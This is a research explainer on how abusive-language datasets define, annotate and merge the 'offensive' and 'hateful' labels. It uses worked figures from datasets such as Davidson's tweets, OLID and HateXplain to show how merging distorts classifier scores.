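# Merging offensive and hateful labels in abusive-language datasets, and whether offensiveness can be annotated objectively

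## What do the labels "offensive" and "hateful" mean?

Abusive language is an umbrella term for insults, threats, profanity used to attack someone, and hate speech. Social media companies and researchers build classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to find abusive language because there are far too many posts for moderators to read. Classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled, and two of the most common labels are "offensive" and "hateful". Offensive text is roughly text that is rude, vulgar or insulting, or that offends people. Hateful text, also called hate speech, attacks or demeans people because of a group characteristic such as race, religion or gender.

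Many datasets put offensive and hateful text into a single class. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does, and about whether annotators, the people who assign the labels, can judge either quality apart from their own feelings. Some treat both judgements as subjective, while others hold that offence is individual but that shared social norms define hate.

### From raw posts to gold labels

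The Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), described in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019), is an example of how such data is created. A random sample of tweets would have contained few offensive ones. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the label. Zampieri and colleagues therefore searched for phrases that often appear in offensive messages, such as "you are" and "gun control", and tried to keep the offensive share at around 30%.

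That share is the base rate, the proportion of texts in a dataset that carry a given label. In OLID it depends largely on the choice of search terms, so it can't be used to estimate how common offensive language is on Twitter. Many other datasets have the same limitation. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets and found that 73 were collected using keyword searches.

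Annotators then receive guidelines, which are written instructions and definitions. OLID's annotators had to decide whether a tweet was offensive, whether an offensive tweet had a target, and whether that target was an individual, a group or something else. Two crowd workers labelled each tweet. They agreed on all three decisions about 60% of the time. When they disagreed, a third worker also labelled the tweet and the majority decided. The result is the gold label, the single label that everyone who later uses the dataset treats as correct.

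Other teams settle disagreements differently. Wang and colleagues counted 48 datasets that used a simple majority rule, 27 that brought in extra annotators and nine that discarded disputed texts. Some teams combine these methods. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) asked three workers to label each post hateful, offensive or normal and took the majority label. The three workers each chose a different label for 919 of the 20,148 posts, and the team left those posts out of its analysis. Dropping disputed texts makes the data cleaner but removes the borderline cases that moderators most need help with.

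Gold labels can be wrong. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier that disagreed with the gold label on 597 of 1,922 HateXplain test posts. Two researchers reread these posts and judged the gold label problematic in 335 of them, including posts labelled "normal" that demeaned people for their identity. This suggests that a fair part of the apparent classifier error on this dataset is disagreement about labels. The figure doesn't estimate the overall rate of label errors, because the researchers did not reread the posts on which the classifier and the label agreed.

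### Scoring a classifier

To train a classifier, researchers adjust its parameters until its outputs match the gold labels on one part of the dataset. They then score it on texts it has not seen. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly positive, where "truly" means "according to the gold label". Recall is the share of true positives that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

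F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

OLID's test set has 860 tweets, of which 240 are offensive, a base rate of 28%. The best classifier that Zampieri and colleagues trained, a neural network, reached a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.63 on the offensive class, for an F1 of 0.70. It flagged roughly 194 tweets, 151 of them correctly, and missed 89 offensive ones. A program that labels every tweet offensive would have perfect recall, a precision equal to the base rate, and an F1 of 0.44 on this test set. At a base rate of 3%, its F1 would be about 0.06, so scores from datasets with different base rates are hard to compare.

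### Scoring the annotators

Before relying on gold labels one would like to know how far the annotators agreed. Raw percentages mislead when one label is rare, because people who nearly always answer "not offensive" will agree most of the time whatever they read. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Suppose three annotators label ten texts. All three label three texts "offensive" and four "not offensive". On each of the other three texts, one annotator says "offensive" and two say "not offensive". Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs whose labels match. All pairs match on seven texts and a third of them match on the other three, which averages to 0.80. "Offensive" makes up 12 of the 30 labels, or 40%, so two labels drawn at random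 would match with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

If the annotators had all labelled the three unanimously offensive texts inoffensive instead, observed agreement would still be 0.80, even though they would no longer agree that any text was offensive. "Offensive" would fall to 10% of the answers, chance agreement would rise to 0.82, and kappa would drop just below zero.

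Zampieri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 for offensive against not offensive. That figure comes from five annotators labelling 21 tweets in a trial round, so it is weak evidence of how well the crowd workers who labelled the rest agreed. For HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues report 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that is interpreted the same way. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) compares HateXplain, at 0.42, with a Portuguese dataset at 0.75. The Portuguese dataset had two expert annotators and two classes, offensive and not offensive, while HateXplain had crowd workers and three classes. The comparison therefore doesn't show which difference matters.

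### The definitions side by side

Low agreement may come from careless annotators, hard texts or the definitions of the labels. Most datasets have a definition. Of the 135 that Wang and colleagues examined, 71 borrowed an earlier definition and 41 wrote their own, while they found no definition in 23. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) says that very few computer science works state what they mean by hate speech, which looks too harsh for papers that introduce datasets. But the definitions differ. The table paraphrases four pairs. HateXplain's wording comes from an appendix of label definitions in *Define Your Terms* (Nghiem, Gupta and Morstatter, 2024), and the last row comes from the prompts for language models in *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages.

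| Source | Offensive | Hateful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zampieri and colleagues | Profanity, or a targeted offence, veiled or direct | No such label; insults and threats against a group come closest |
| Founta and colleagues | Profanity or very rude language, used in order to insult a person or group | Language that expresses hatred, or is meant to demean or insult, on the basis of race, religion, disability, gender and so on |
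| Mathew and colleagues | Rude, hurtful or obscene language used to upset or embarrass people | Language that attacks, demeans, threatens or insults a group for its race, religion, age or other traits |
| *AfriHate* | Inappropriate words such as swearing or name-calling, which may upset people | Public speech that expresses hate or encourages violence towards people for their race, religion, gender and so on |

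The definitions in the middle column mix criteria based on the words used, the speaker's intent and the reader's reaction. OLID's definition is mostly about words, since any swearing counts. Founta's and HateXplain's add a purpose, to insult or to upset. AfriHate's adds an effect on readers. A definition by Maarten Sap and colleagues, also in the appendix by Nghiem and colleagues, goes furthest in that direction and counts a post as offensive if anyone could take it that way. A post can easily meet one criterion but not another. Two friends who swear at each other affectionately use the words without the intent, and a kindly meant remark about someone's weight can hurt without any rude words. An annotator using OLID's definition and one using Sap's would label both cases differently, even if each applied their definition correctly.

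Definitions of hate are more consistent in their central criterion. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) compares four English datasets whose definitions range in wording from "abuse" to prejudice-driven hostility, and in all four, text is hateful because of the target's group membership. Definitions vary more in which groups they cover. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) compares the guidelines of four Twitter datasets and finds that one covered only women and immigrants, another any minority, and the other two groups in general. One set of guidelines also treated a sexist or racial slur as enough by itself to make a tweet hateful, so wording can be a criterion for hate too.

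Definitions also differ in how severe a text must be to count as hateful. In a definition by Cagri Toraman and colleagues, which Nghiem and colleagues reproduce, hate requires a threat, a call for harm or something similar, while text that humiliates or discriminates against a group is only offensive. Under HateXplain's guidelines, the same text would be hateful. Some writers try to set the boundary by using the term "protected group", but *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), which breaks 20 definitions into 14 elements, objects that this term also needs a definition, which varies with culture and law.

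There is some evidence that ordinary annotators distinguish offensive from hateful content. Founta and colleagues had 10 to 20 people label each of 88 inappropriate tweets, allowing them to choose several labels per tweet. "Offensive" and "abusive" tended to be applied to the same tweets (a correlation of 0.32), while "offensive" and "hateful" showed no significant correlation. The sample is small, though, and the team also found that annotators frequently confused "offensive" with "hateful" on individual tweets.

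### Four combinations

If "offensive" refers to wording and "hateful" to an attack on a group, a text can have either property without the other. The invented examples below use a fictional nationality.

| | Hateful | Not hateful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive wording | "Bloody Ruritanians, thick as bricks, every last one." | "Which idiot parked this damn van across my drive?" |
| Polite wording | "With respect, Ruritanians are not suited to positions of trust." | "The Ruritanian bakery closes at five." |

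People tend to forget that a text can be both polite and hateful. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) argues that a definition of hate speech has to cover such texts, because they can justify discrimination against a group without evidently offensive language. They may even sound like praise. In *Subjective Isms?* (2024), Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat give the example of the claim that women need to be protected, which they say implies that women are inferior.

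### How the two labels relate

Papers contradict one another about how "offensive" relates to similar terms. *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023) collects every statement in 23 papers about which concept contains which. One paper treats toxic speech as a kind of offensive speech, and another does the reverse. Some treat abusive language as part of offensive language, and others use the two as synonyms. The survey does not tabulate hate speech, but it inadvertently illustrates the problem by listing under "offensive" a phrase about harm to disadvantaged groups that *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) applies to hate speech.

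There are three views of how hate speech relates to offensive language. The first is that hate speech is a subset of offensive language. Yin and Zubiaga state this outright, and OLID's hierarchy works the same way. Of OLID's 4,640 offensive tweets, 1,152 target a group, and Zampieri and colleagues say that many of these correspond to what people usually call hate speech. Not all of them do, since the groups include political affiliations. This view has trouble with politely worded attacks, like the remark about Ruritanians. If the annotator answers "not offensive" at the top of the hierarchy, the tweet gets no target label and the attack on a group disappears from the data. OLID's guidelines do allow for "veiled" offence, so whether the attack is recorded depends on whether the annotator recognises it.

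The second view makes the labels mutually exclusive. Mathew and colleagues assume that each text is hateful, offensive or normal, and Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante (2026), in *MexHat*, still use three such classes for Mexican Spanish videos. "Offensive" then means, in effect, "offensive but not hateful". Annotators can now label the polite remark "hateful", but the crude one gets the same label, so the dataset no longer records that their wording differs. The MexHat annotators disagreed on about a third of the videos, most often over whether a video was offensive or had no negative content, and less often over whether it was offensive or hateful.

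On the third view, the labels are separate dimensions, so annotators should judge both whether each text is hateful and whether it is offensive. Cercas Curry and colleagues call hate and offence "orthogonal", meaning that they differ in scope, content and purpose. They argue that the presence of a stereotype makes a statement hateful, regardless of how any particular reader feels about it. Few datasets are structured to record the two judgements separately. Wang and colleagues counted 54 datasets with hierarchical labels, 24 with exclusive classes and only seven with parallel sets of labels, though these counts cover all kinds of labels, not just hate and offence.

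Whether hateful text is a subset of offensive text depends on what "offensive" means. If it means crudely worded, the subset view is false, because a sentence can be both polite and hateful. If it means that somebody could take offence, as Sap defines it, the subset view is true almost by definition, because the people a hateful text attacks could take offence at it. Cercas Curry and colleagues mean the individual reader's reaction. In that sense the two labels do vary separately, since the same stereotype can outrage one reader but not another.

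## How do the two labels come to be merged, and why?

Some datasets are released with a merged label, a single class for both offensive and hateful text, because annotators answered only one broad question. Others start with separate labels, which researchers merge later when they reuse the data and want fewer classes, or when they combine datasets whose labels don't match. Some texts go through more than one of these steps.

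### One broad question

HASOC (Hate Speech and Offensive Content Identification) is a series of competitions that has published labelled data in German, Hindi, English and other languages since 2019. Its first task has two labels, "hate and offensive" and "not hate and offensive". *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) defines the positive class as posts that contain "Hate, offensive, and profane content". Despite the "and", the accompanying examples show that one of the three is enough. They include a tweet insulting Jon Snow, a character in *Game of Thrones*, and a tweet whose only visible offence is the word "bullshit". The following year's definition, in *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2021* (2021), replaces "and" with "or". It also excludes normal language that offends nobody, since it might be youth slang.

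In 2020, HASOC's organisers set a second task that splits the positive class into hate, offensive and profane, so anyone who uses the second set of labels can still separate hateful from offensive content. *Multi-Task Learning with Sentiment, Emotion, and Target Detection to Recognize Hate Speech* (2021) describes another two-level competition, whose organisers merged profanity, insult and abuse into one class for the coarser task.

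The broad class is very mixed. *HarmPot* (2024) compares HASOC's labels with ratings of each text's potential to cause offline harm, on a scale from 0 to 3. Most of the hate texts were rated 3, most of the profane ones 0 or 1, and the offensive ones anywhere from 0 to 2. *HarmPot* attributes the surprisingly low ratings to the breadth of HASOC's definition.

Prompts for language models can also merge the labels. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) had four language models label texts from the web. The models were told to answer 1 if a text was "Hate/Offensive/Sexism/Toxic/Political/COVID-related Hate Speech" and 2 if it was neutral, so they could not label a text as rude but not hateful.

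The survey of 135 datasets by Wang and colleagues gives an idea of how often annotation begins with a two-way choice.

| Scheme | Datasets | What the annotator does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | 34 | Answers one yes-or-no question |
| Multi-class | 24 | Picks exactly one of three or more classes |
| Multi-label | 4 | Picks every label that applies |
| Hierarchical | 54 | Answers a general question, then narrower ones |
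| Parallel | 7 | Answers several separate questions |

These add up to 123; the survey also mentions datasets that label individual words. Of the 54 hierarchical datasets, 43 start with a yes-or-no question. Counting these with the binary datasets, the first decision is between two classes in 77 datasets, or 57% of the total. These datasets merge the labels only if the question is a broad one about toxicity or abuse, rather than a narrow one about hate. Wang and colleagues object to the binary scheme because it loses distinctions within hate, and they think the hierarchical datasets partly share this problem because of their opening question. The weakness of the multi-class scheme is that it assumes clear boundaries between the classes.

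### Fewer classes on reuse

A researcher who wants to reduce three classes (hateful, offensive and neither) to two must decide what to do with text that is offensive but not hateful. Researchers using the Twitter dataset by Davidson and colleagues have variously merged this text with the hateful class, merged it with the neither class, and discarded it. The dataset contains 24,783 tweets, of which 1,430 are hateful, 19,190 offensive and 4,163 neither.

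Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi (2025), in *Efficient Hate Speech Detection*, combined the hateful and offensive tweets into one "hateful" class and justified this by citing recent work that had done the same. Dang and colleagues also merged the labels in these tweets, in HateXplain and in a Vietnamese dataset, to train and test on sixteen datasets with one pair of labels. They acknowledge that this simplification may conflate different phenomena, and that a classifier trained this way may do worse on datasets that keep the distinction.

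Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, separated hate speech from offensive language in Davidson's tweets. They study how to estimate a language model's error rate when a second model, the judge, checks most of its answers. Their prompt for the tweets defines 1 as hate speech and 0 as "not hate speech (including offensive language)". A tweet gets a 1 only if it expresses hatred toward a protected group, is meant to be derogatory and is meant to humiliate or insult the group's members. The judge's prompt adds that profanity, lewdness and personal attacks don't count unless they target a group. The researchers followed the category that each dataset was about, so their prompt for Jigsaw, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, groups obscenity, personal insults and identity-based hate together under "toxic".

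*Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) takes the hateful tweets as positives and the normal ones as negatives, and leaves out the offensive ones. The table applies each rule to the original counts. The last column gives the F1 of a program that labels every tweet hateful.

| Offensive tweets | Hateful | Not hateful | Base rate of hate | F1 of flagging everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
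| Count as hateful | 20,620 | 4,163 | 83.2% | 0.91 |
| Left out | 1,430 | 4,163 | 25.6% | 0.41 |
| Count as not hateful | 1,430 | 23,353 | 5.8% | 0.11 |

Two papers can both report an F1 for "hate speech detection" on Davidson's data even though their tasks are very different. Leaving the offensive tweets out avoids mislabelling them, but makes the task easier than real moderation because the classifier never has to tell a hateful tweet from a merely vulgar one.

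Relabelling can also broaden "hate" in other ways. *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses 13,000 texts in six classes (offensive, anti-state, anti-religion, sexist, racist and "others"). For its two-class experiment, it groups everything related to hate, abuse or harmful behaviour as "hate". It also runs an experiment with all six classes, so the merged label doesn't replace the original ones.

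Other researchers call the merged class "offensive". In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to help them choose tweets for a study of annotator disagreement. Their training data, from Founta and colleagues, had four classes: spam, normal, abusive and hateful. They removed the spam, merged abusive and hateful into "offensive", and renamed normal "non-offensive". They picked this dataset because it covers several kinds of offensive language and could serve as general background knowledge about verbal abuse. The merging did little harm here because the classifiers only helped to select tweets, which people then labelled afresh.

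Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, used a broader rule. They wanted to test an OLID-trained classifier on MLMA, whose English, French and Arabic texts can carry any combination of the labels normal, offensive, abusive, hateful, disrespectful and fearful. They relabelled texts marked only "normal" as "not offensive" and all others as "offensive", even those marked only "fearful". Under this rule, 88% of the English texts they set aside for testing count as offensive. They call the mapping an approximation, which seems fair.

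"Offensive" is a safer name for a merged class than "hate". On a broad definition, most hateful text is also offensive, so the label is vague but usually true. Calling the merged class "hate" mislabels most of its members, at least in Davidson's data, where most offensive text isn't hateful.

### Pooling datasets

Pooling datasets adds to the confusion because each has its own definitions. Abusaqer and colleagues combined Davidson's tweets with a set of racist and sexist tweets and a set of comments that annotators had marked as insulting or not. They relabeled the 1,742 insulting comments as "hateful", although the annotators had not been asked whether the comments attacked a group. Of the 27,761 "hateful" texts in the pooled dataset, 20,932, or three quarters, were originally labeled offensive or insulting.

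*BengaliSent140* (2026) combines seven Bengali datasets and merges labels such as hate, abusive, toxic and cyberbullying into "hate", which gives 68,548 hateful texts and 71,244 others. It says this preserves the intent of the original annotations, but it cannot preserve the intent of an annotator who had "hate" available and chose "abusive" instead.

According to *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers* (Chapagain et al., 2025), the creators of MetaHate reviewed more than 60 datasets and reduced the labels in 36 of them to hate and non-hate. MetaHate is larger, with 1,226,202 distinct comments, about 21% of them labelled as hate.

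Pooling datasets can also bring in labels that were merged years earlier. Twelve of the sixteen datasets that Dang and colleagues used already had two classes, so they needed no mapping. The twelve include HASOC and the dataset from a 2019 German competition on offensive language, and offensive texts from both ended up in the "hate" class without Dang and colleagues merging any labels.

### The case for merging

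The best argument for merging is that hateful text is rare. If 0.1% of tweets are hateful, the low end of the range from Founta and colleagues, a team that labels 10,000 random tweets will find about ten, too few for a classifier to learn much from. Even a broad class is small in ordinary text. Dang and colleagues collected about 240,000 web texts without searching for hateful words, and their language models, using the broad prompt quoted above, labeled only 1.3% to 2.0% of them positive. Merging gives the classifier more positive examples and often a better balance between classes. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026) reports that in OLID the larger class outnumbers the smaller by about 2 to 1 on whether a tweet is offensive, but by 7.5 to 1 on whether an offensive tweet has a target.

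This is a good reason to merge if the aim is to detect abusive language in general, but merging doesn't help much if the aim is to detect hate. It gives Davidson's dataset 14 times as many positives, but annotators judged 93% of them not hateful. Researchers can also deal with rarity without merging the labels. Founta et al. mixed their random sample with tweets that had strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word, though this will tend to miss politely worded hate. Chapagain et al. gave the rarer class more weight in training.

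Annotators also confuse the two labels. If they can't apply the distinction consistently, a classifier trained on their answers will partly learn noise, and it may be more honest to record only what they agree on. Merging would also make usable the 919 HateXplain posts that got one vote for each of the three labels, since each would then have a two-to-one majority for the merged class.

Founta and colleagues tested which labels annotators confused before labelling their main dataset. They started with seven labels, ran three trial rounds, and merged or removed those that annotators often mixed up. After the trials, "offensive", "aggressive" and "cyberbullying" were no longer separate labels, but "hateful" and "abusive" were both kept. Founta and colleagues also criticise earlier researchers for combining labels under an umbrella term without justifying it. Leonardelli and colleagues later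 merged "hateful" and "abusive", which the trials had kept separate. Merging also doesn't resolve disagreement over whether a text is offensive at all, which was the more common kind of disagreement in MexHat. Confusion therefore justifies merging labels only when a trial has shown that annotators can't separate them under the guidelines in use.

Researchers also merge labels to make datasets comparable. Reducing three classes to two takes a line of code, but splitting two into three requires relabelling the data, so researchers who want to use many datasets together are more or less forced to use the coarsest labels among them. *Empirical Evaluation of Public HateSpeech Datasets* (2024) reduces every dataset to "hate" and "not-hate" for this reason, before comparing how suitable they are for training. MetaHate uses two classes because most existing datasets have two, and for ease of use.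 Without some such step, each classifier would have scores only on its own dataset, and researchers couldn't tell which methods work across datasets.

The same label name may not mean the same thing in different datasets. Wang and colleagues warn that two datasets with the same scheme can rest on different ideas of hate. Ren and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Their classifier's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.80 on OLID but only 0.43 on the English part of MLMA, where labelling every text offensive would score about 0.47. They attribute the gap mostly to differing annotation standards, since MLMA includes a lot of indirect discrimination without swearing while OLID leans towards direct profanity and insults. Giving the datasets the same two labels didn't make them interchangeable, though the comparison can't separate the effect of annotation standards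 from differences in topic or class balance, or from the effects of the researchers' own mapping.

Dang and colleagues also warn that recall may look better than it should on datasets whose positive class was already broad. The need to make datasets comparable justifies merging labels to test how well methods detect abuse across many sources, provided the researchers report each dataset separately and keep the original labels, but it doesn't justify calling the result a test of hate speech detection.

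The last argument is practical. A platform that forbids both insults and hate speech may at first only need to know that a post probably breaks some rule. Large language models cost much more per post than small classifiers, and Ren and colleagues point out that this is a serious obstacle when a system has to score every incoming post. A small classifier with a broad label can do this first check and pass the posts it flags to a person or a slower system for finer distinctions.

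In OLID, a third of the tweets are offensive, 88% of those have a target, and 27% of the targets are groups. Attacks on groups therefore make up about 8% of all the tweets, but about 24% of the offensive ones. For someone looking for these attacks, a first pass that perfectly picked out the offensive tweets would cut the reading by two thirds and lose none of the attacks that OLID's annotators recorded.

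A merged label suits this use, as long as a second pass really happens. Anything the first pass misses never reaches the second, so the broad class has to include polite hate as well as swearing. The argument no longer holds once the platform's response depends on the category, for example if hate speech leads to a ban and swearing to a warning, or if the platform publishes figures on hate. Treating Davidson's merged class as a count of hateful tweets would overstate the number fourteenfold.

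## What does a classifier learn from the merged label?

A classifier trained on a merged label learns to separate offensive and hateful text from everything else. Its training does not reward it for distinguishing hate from offence, so what it learns depends on which of the two makes up most of the positive class. In the Twitter dataset by Davidson and colleagues, the overwhelming majority of positive examples are offensive rather than hateful.

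### A worked example

Davidson and colleagues collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. Their paper reports rounded shares of 5% hateful, 76% offensive and 16.6% neither. The released counts are close to these shares and also appear in *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech classifiers. Its creators trained models on these tweets. In both sets of figures, about 83% of the tweets are not labeled "neither", so they become positive when the hateful and offensive labels are merged.

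A classifier that detected the merged class perfectly would flag 20,620 tweets, of which 1,430 are hateful, or about 7% (6% using the paper's rounded shares). As a detector of hate, it would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.07 and an F1 of 0.13. The table uses the released counts to compare this classifier with three other hypothetical ones.

| What the classifier flags | F1 on the merged label | F1 on hate |
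| --- | --- | --- |
| Every tweet | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| All offensive and hateful tweets, nothing else | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| All offensive tweets, no hateful ones | 0.96 | 0 |
| All hateful tweets, nothing else | 0.13 | 1.00 |

For someone looking for hate, a classifier that learns the merged label perfectly is hardly better than one that flags everything. Because hateful tweets are such a small part of the positive class, a perfect hate detector would score poorly on the merged label, and a classifier that misses every hateful tweet can still score 0.96.

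Researchers still report scores on this merged label. *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation* (2025) merges the two classes "for simplicity" and tests on a fifth of the tweets, which would include roughly 4,100 positives, about 290 of them hateful. This test can show that a method finds abusive language, but there are so few hateful tweets that they barely affect the result.

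Training on the merged label does not train a classifier to score hateful tweets above merely vulgar ones. Since classifiers usually give each text a score rather than a yes or no, a moderator could still look for hate among the highest-scoring texts. This may work to some extent, because many hateful tweets contain several slurs.

### Why swear words dominate

A simple classifier compares how often a word appears in positive and in negative texts. The larger the ratio, the more the word counts as evidence. The frequencies below are invented, but the class sizes come from Davidson's dataset.

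| | Swear word | Phrase such as "have no right to be here" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of hateful tweets containing it | 50% | 20% |
| Share of offensive tweets containing it | 50% | 0% |
| Share of neither tweets containing it | 1% | 1% |
| Ratio, merged class against neither | 50 | 1.4 |
| Ratio, hateful against all others | 1.2 | 112 |

The phrase appears in 286 hateful tweets, which is a fifth of the hateful class but only 1.4% of the merged class. It also appears in 1% of the "neither" tweets, so it is almost useless to a merged classifier. The swear word is excellent evidence for the merged class. With a separate hate label, the phrase becomes strong evidence of hate, while the swear word becomes nearly useless for separating hateful tweets from offensive ones because it is equally common in both.

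Neural networks also use word order and context, so they can learn more than a list of words. But they learn from the same labels. If swear words are enough to identify most of the positive class, the network gains little from learning to recognize attacks on a group.

### The original three-class result

Davidson and colleagues kept the labels separate, which helped but didn't solve the problem. They used logistic regression, which gives each feature of a text a weight and adds the weights up. The features included single words, sequences of two or three words, grammatical patterns, readability and sentiment. The classifier scored each of the three classes and chose the one with the highest score.

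The classifier's overall precision was 0.91 and its recall 0.90. For the hateful class alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61, for an F1 of 0.51. This weaker performance has little effect on the overall figures because so few tweets are hateful.

Precision was low because offensive tweets far outnumber hateful ones. The classifier labelled only about 5% of the 19,190 offensive tweets as hateful, but that is about 960 tweets, more than the roughly 870 hateful tweets it found (61% of 1,430). It also labelled about 2% of the neither class as hateful, which adds about 80 errors. Of the roughly 1,910 tweets it labelled hateful, about 870 were correct, a precision of 0.46, which agrees with the reported 0.44 allowing for rounding. To reach a precision of 0.8 with the same recall, the classifier would have to mislabel no more than about 220 of the 23,353 tweets that aren't hateful, an error rate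 below 1%.

Davidson and colleagues trained the final model on the whole dataset and then used it to label the same tweets, so if the scores come from that run, they are probably somewhat too high. Even so, their simple 2017 classifier, trained with separate labels, scored 0.51 at finding hate in these tweets, about four times the 0.13 that a perfect detector of the merged class would get.

The classifier's errors show that it relied on slurs. The tweets it rated most likely to be hateful tended to contain several racial or homophobic slurs, but many of the offensive tweets it wrongly called hateful also contained several slurs. Some of these were just quotations from rap lyrics, so the errors affect some ways of speaking more than others. Davidson and colleagues also cite an earlier study of anti-Black racism by Kwok and Wang, in which 86% of the tweets categorised as racist were put in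 that category because they contained offensive words.

The classifier missed some hateful tweets that contained no swear words. It labelled one tweet as neither hateful nor offensive, although the writer claimed that people who aren't Anglo-Saxon Protestants have no right to be alive in the United States. It was also less reliable on rarer kinds of hate, such as a call to demolish Chinatown. Separating the hateful and offensive labels doesn't solve this problem if most of the hateful examples are full of slurs, which is likely when researchers find tweets by searching for a list of hate terms. Davidson and colleagues recommend looking for hateful training examples that don't depend on particular keywords.

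Some of the apparent errors were probably mistakes in the gold labels. Annotators had labelled two tweets hateful that the classifier labelled offensive. One was a joke about curiosity that contained a swear word, and the other complained about the racist name of an American football team. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the annotators skimmed these tweets and reacted to single words. If so, the annotators also relied partly on swear words, and a classifier that accurately reproduces their labels will make the same mistake.

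### How much hate contains no swear words?

In *THOS* (Almohaimeed et al., 2023), five experts labeled 8,282 tweets, deciding separately whether each tweet promoted hatred and whether it contained offensive words, meaning swear words.

| | Hateful | Not hateful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contains offensive words | 1,523 | 933 |
| Contains none | 1,878 | 3,948 |

Of the 3,401 hateful tweets, 55% contain no offensive words, so a program that flagged every tweet with offensive words and no others would miss them. Of the tweets it flagged, 38% would not be hateful. Its F1 on hate would be 0.52.

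Almohaimeed and colleagues searched for the names of countries, religions and ethnic groups after words such as "all" or "most of the", which is a good way to find sweeping statements about groups. The 55% is therefore not an estimate for Twitter as a whole. Davidson's search terms were more likely to find slurs. THOS also defines hate more broadly than most, because it includes hatred of an individual, but that doesn't explain the result. The share without offensive words is 54% for hateful tweets about religion and 47% for those about ethnicity or race. It is 73% for politics, but that is based on only 112 hateful tweets.

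Merging the labels in this dataset would produce a class of 4,334 tweets, of which 78% are hateful, compared with 7% of the merged class in Davidson's data. A merged label can therefore be a tolerable substitute for a hate label in one dataset and nearly useless in another, depending on how the researchers collected the texts.

### Training on a broad label and testing on narrower ones

The evidence so far comes from counts and one old classifier. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) tested more directly what a broad label misses. They trained BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The "toxic" label covered anything rude, hateful, aggressive or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a conversation. They then tested the classifier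 on tweets from two other datasets with narrower labels.

| Label of the test tweets | Number | Classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive | 27,150 | 94% |
| Hateful | 4,965 | 62% |
| Racist | 1,976 | 35% |
| Sexist | 3,430 | 26% |
| Normal | 53,851 | 96% |

The macro-F1 was 0.90, which is normally a very good result on unfamiliar data. But hateful, racist and sexist tweets made up 28% of the positive tweets and about 78% of the misses. The classifier had learned to recognise general abuse but was much worse at recognising attacks on groups.

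Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko also sorted the texts by topic. In one topic, which consisted almost entirely of insults and profanity, the classifier caught at least 99% of the tweets in each positive class but correctly classified only 26% of the normal tweets. The topic had few normal tweets, perhaps 50, but this result is what one would expect from a classifier that has learned to treat swearing as toxic regardless of context.

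The change from Wikipedia to Twitter can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier did very well on abusive tweets. But topics matter too. More than half of the Wikipedia comments were about subjects such as editing and article sources, which hardly anyone discusses on Twitter. Removing the harmless comments on these subjects from the training data raised the share of hateful tweets the classifier found from 62% to 67%, and of racist tweets from 35% to 40%. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko also point out that the Wikipedia data contained hateful comments, but too few and about too narrow a range of groups. A broad label might work better for hate if hateful examples made up more of the class.

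Tripling the training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments of the same kind, half toxic and half normal, didn't change the results. Training on equal numbers of the two classes, instead of the original ratio of about one to ten, helped the classifier find more hateful, racist and sexist tweets but also made it misclassify more normal ones. The macro-F1 was nearly the same either way, at 0.896 and 0.899, so it didn't reflect this trade-off.

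### The merged class compared with other classes

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared the texts of six datasets without training a classifier. They converted the words of each message into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings, and averaged these to get one vector per class. They could then measure how similar any two classes were, regardless of what the classes were called.

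One of their classes was the merged version of Davidson's data. The closest class to it was Davidson's offensive class, followed by two classes of misogynous or sexist tweets, a class combining racist and sexist tweets, and a class of toxic Wikipedia comments. Davidson's hateful class wasn't among the five closest. This is expected, since 93% of the merged class is offensive but not hateful, and it confirms that the hateful tweets have little influence on the class as a whole. The hateful class was closest to Wikipedia comments labelled as identity-based hate and to hate speech in a dataset about women and immigrants.

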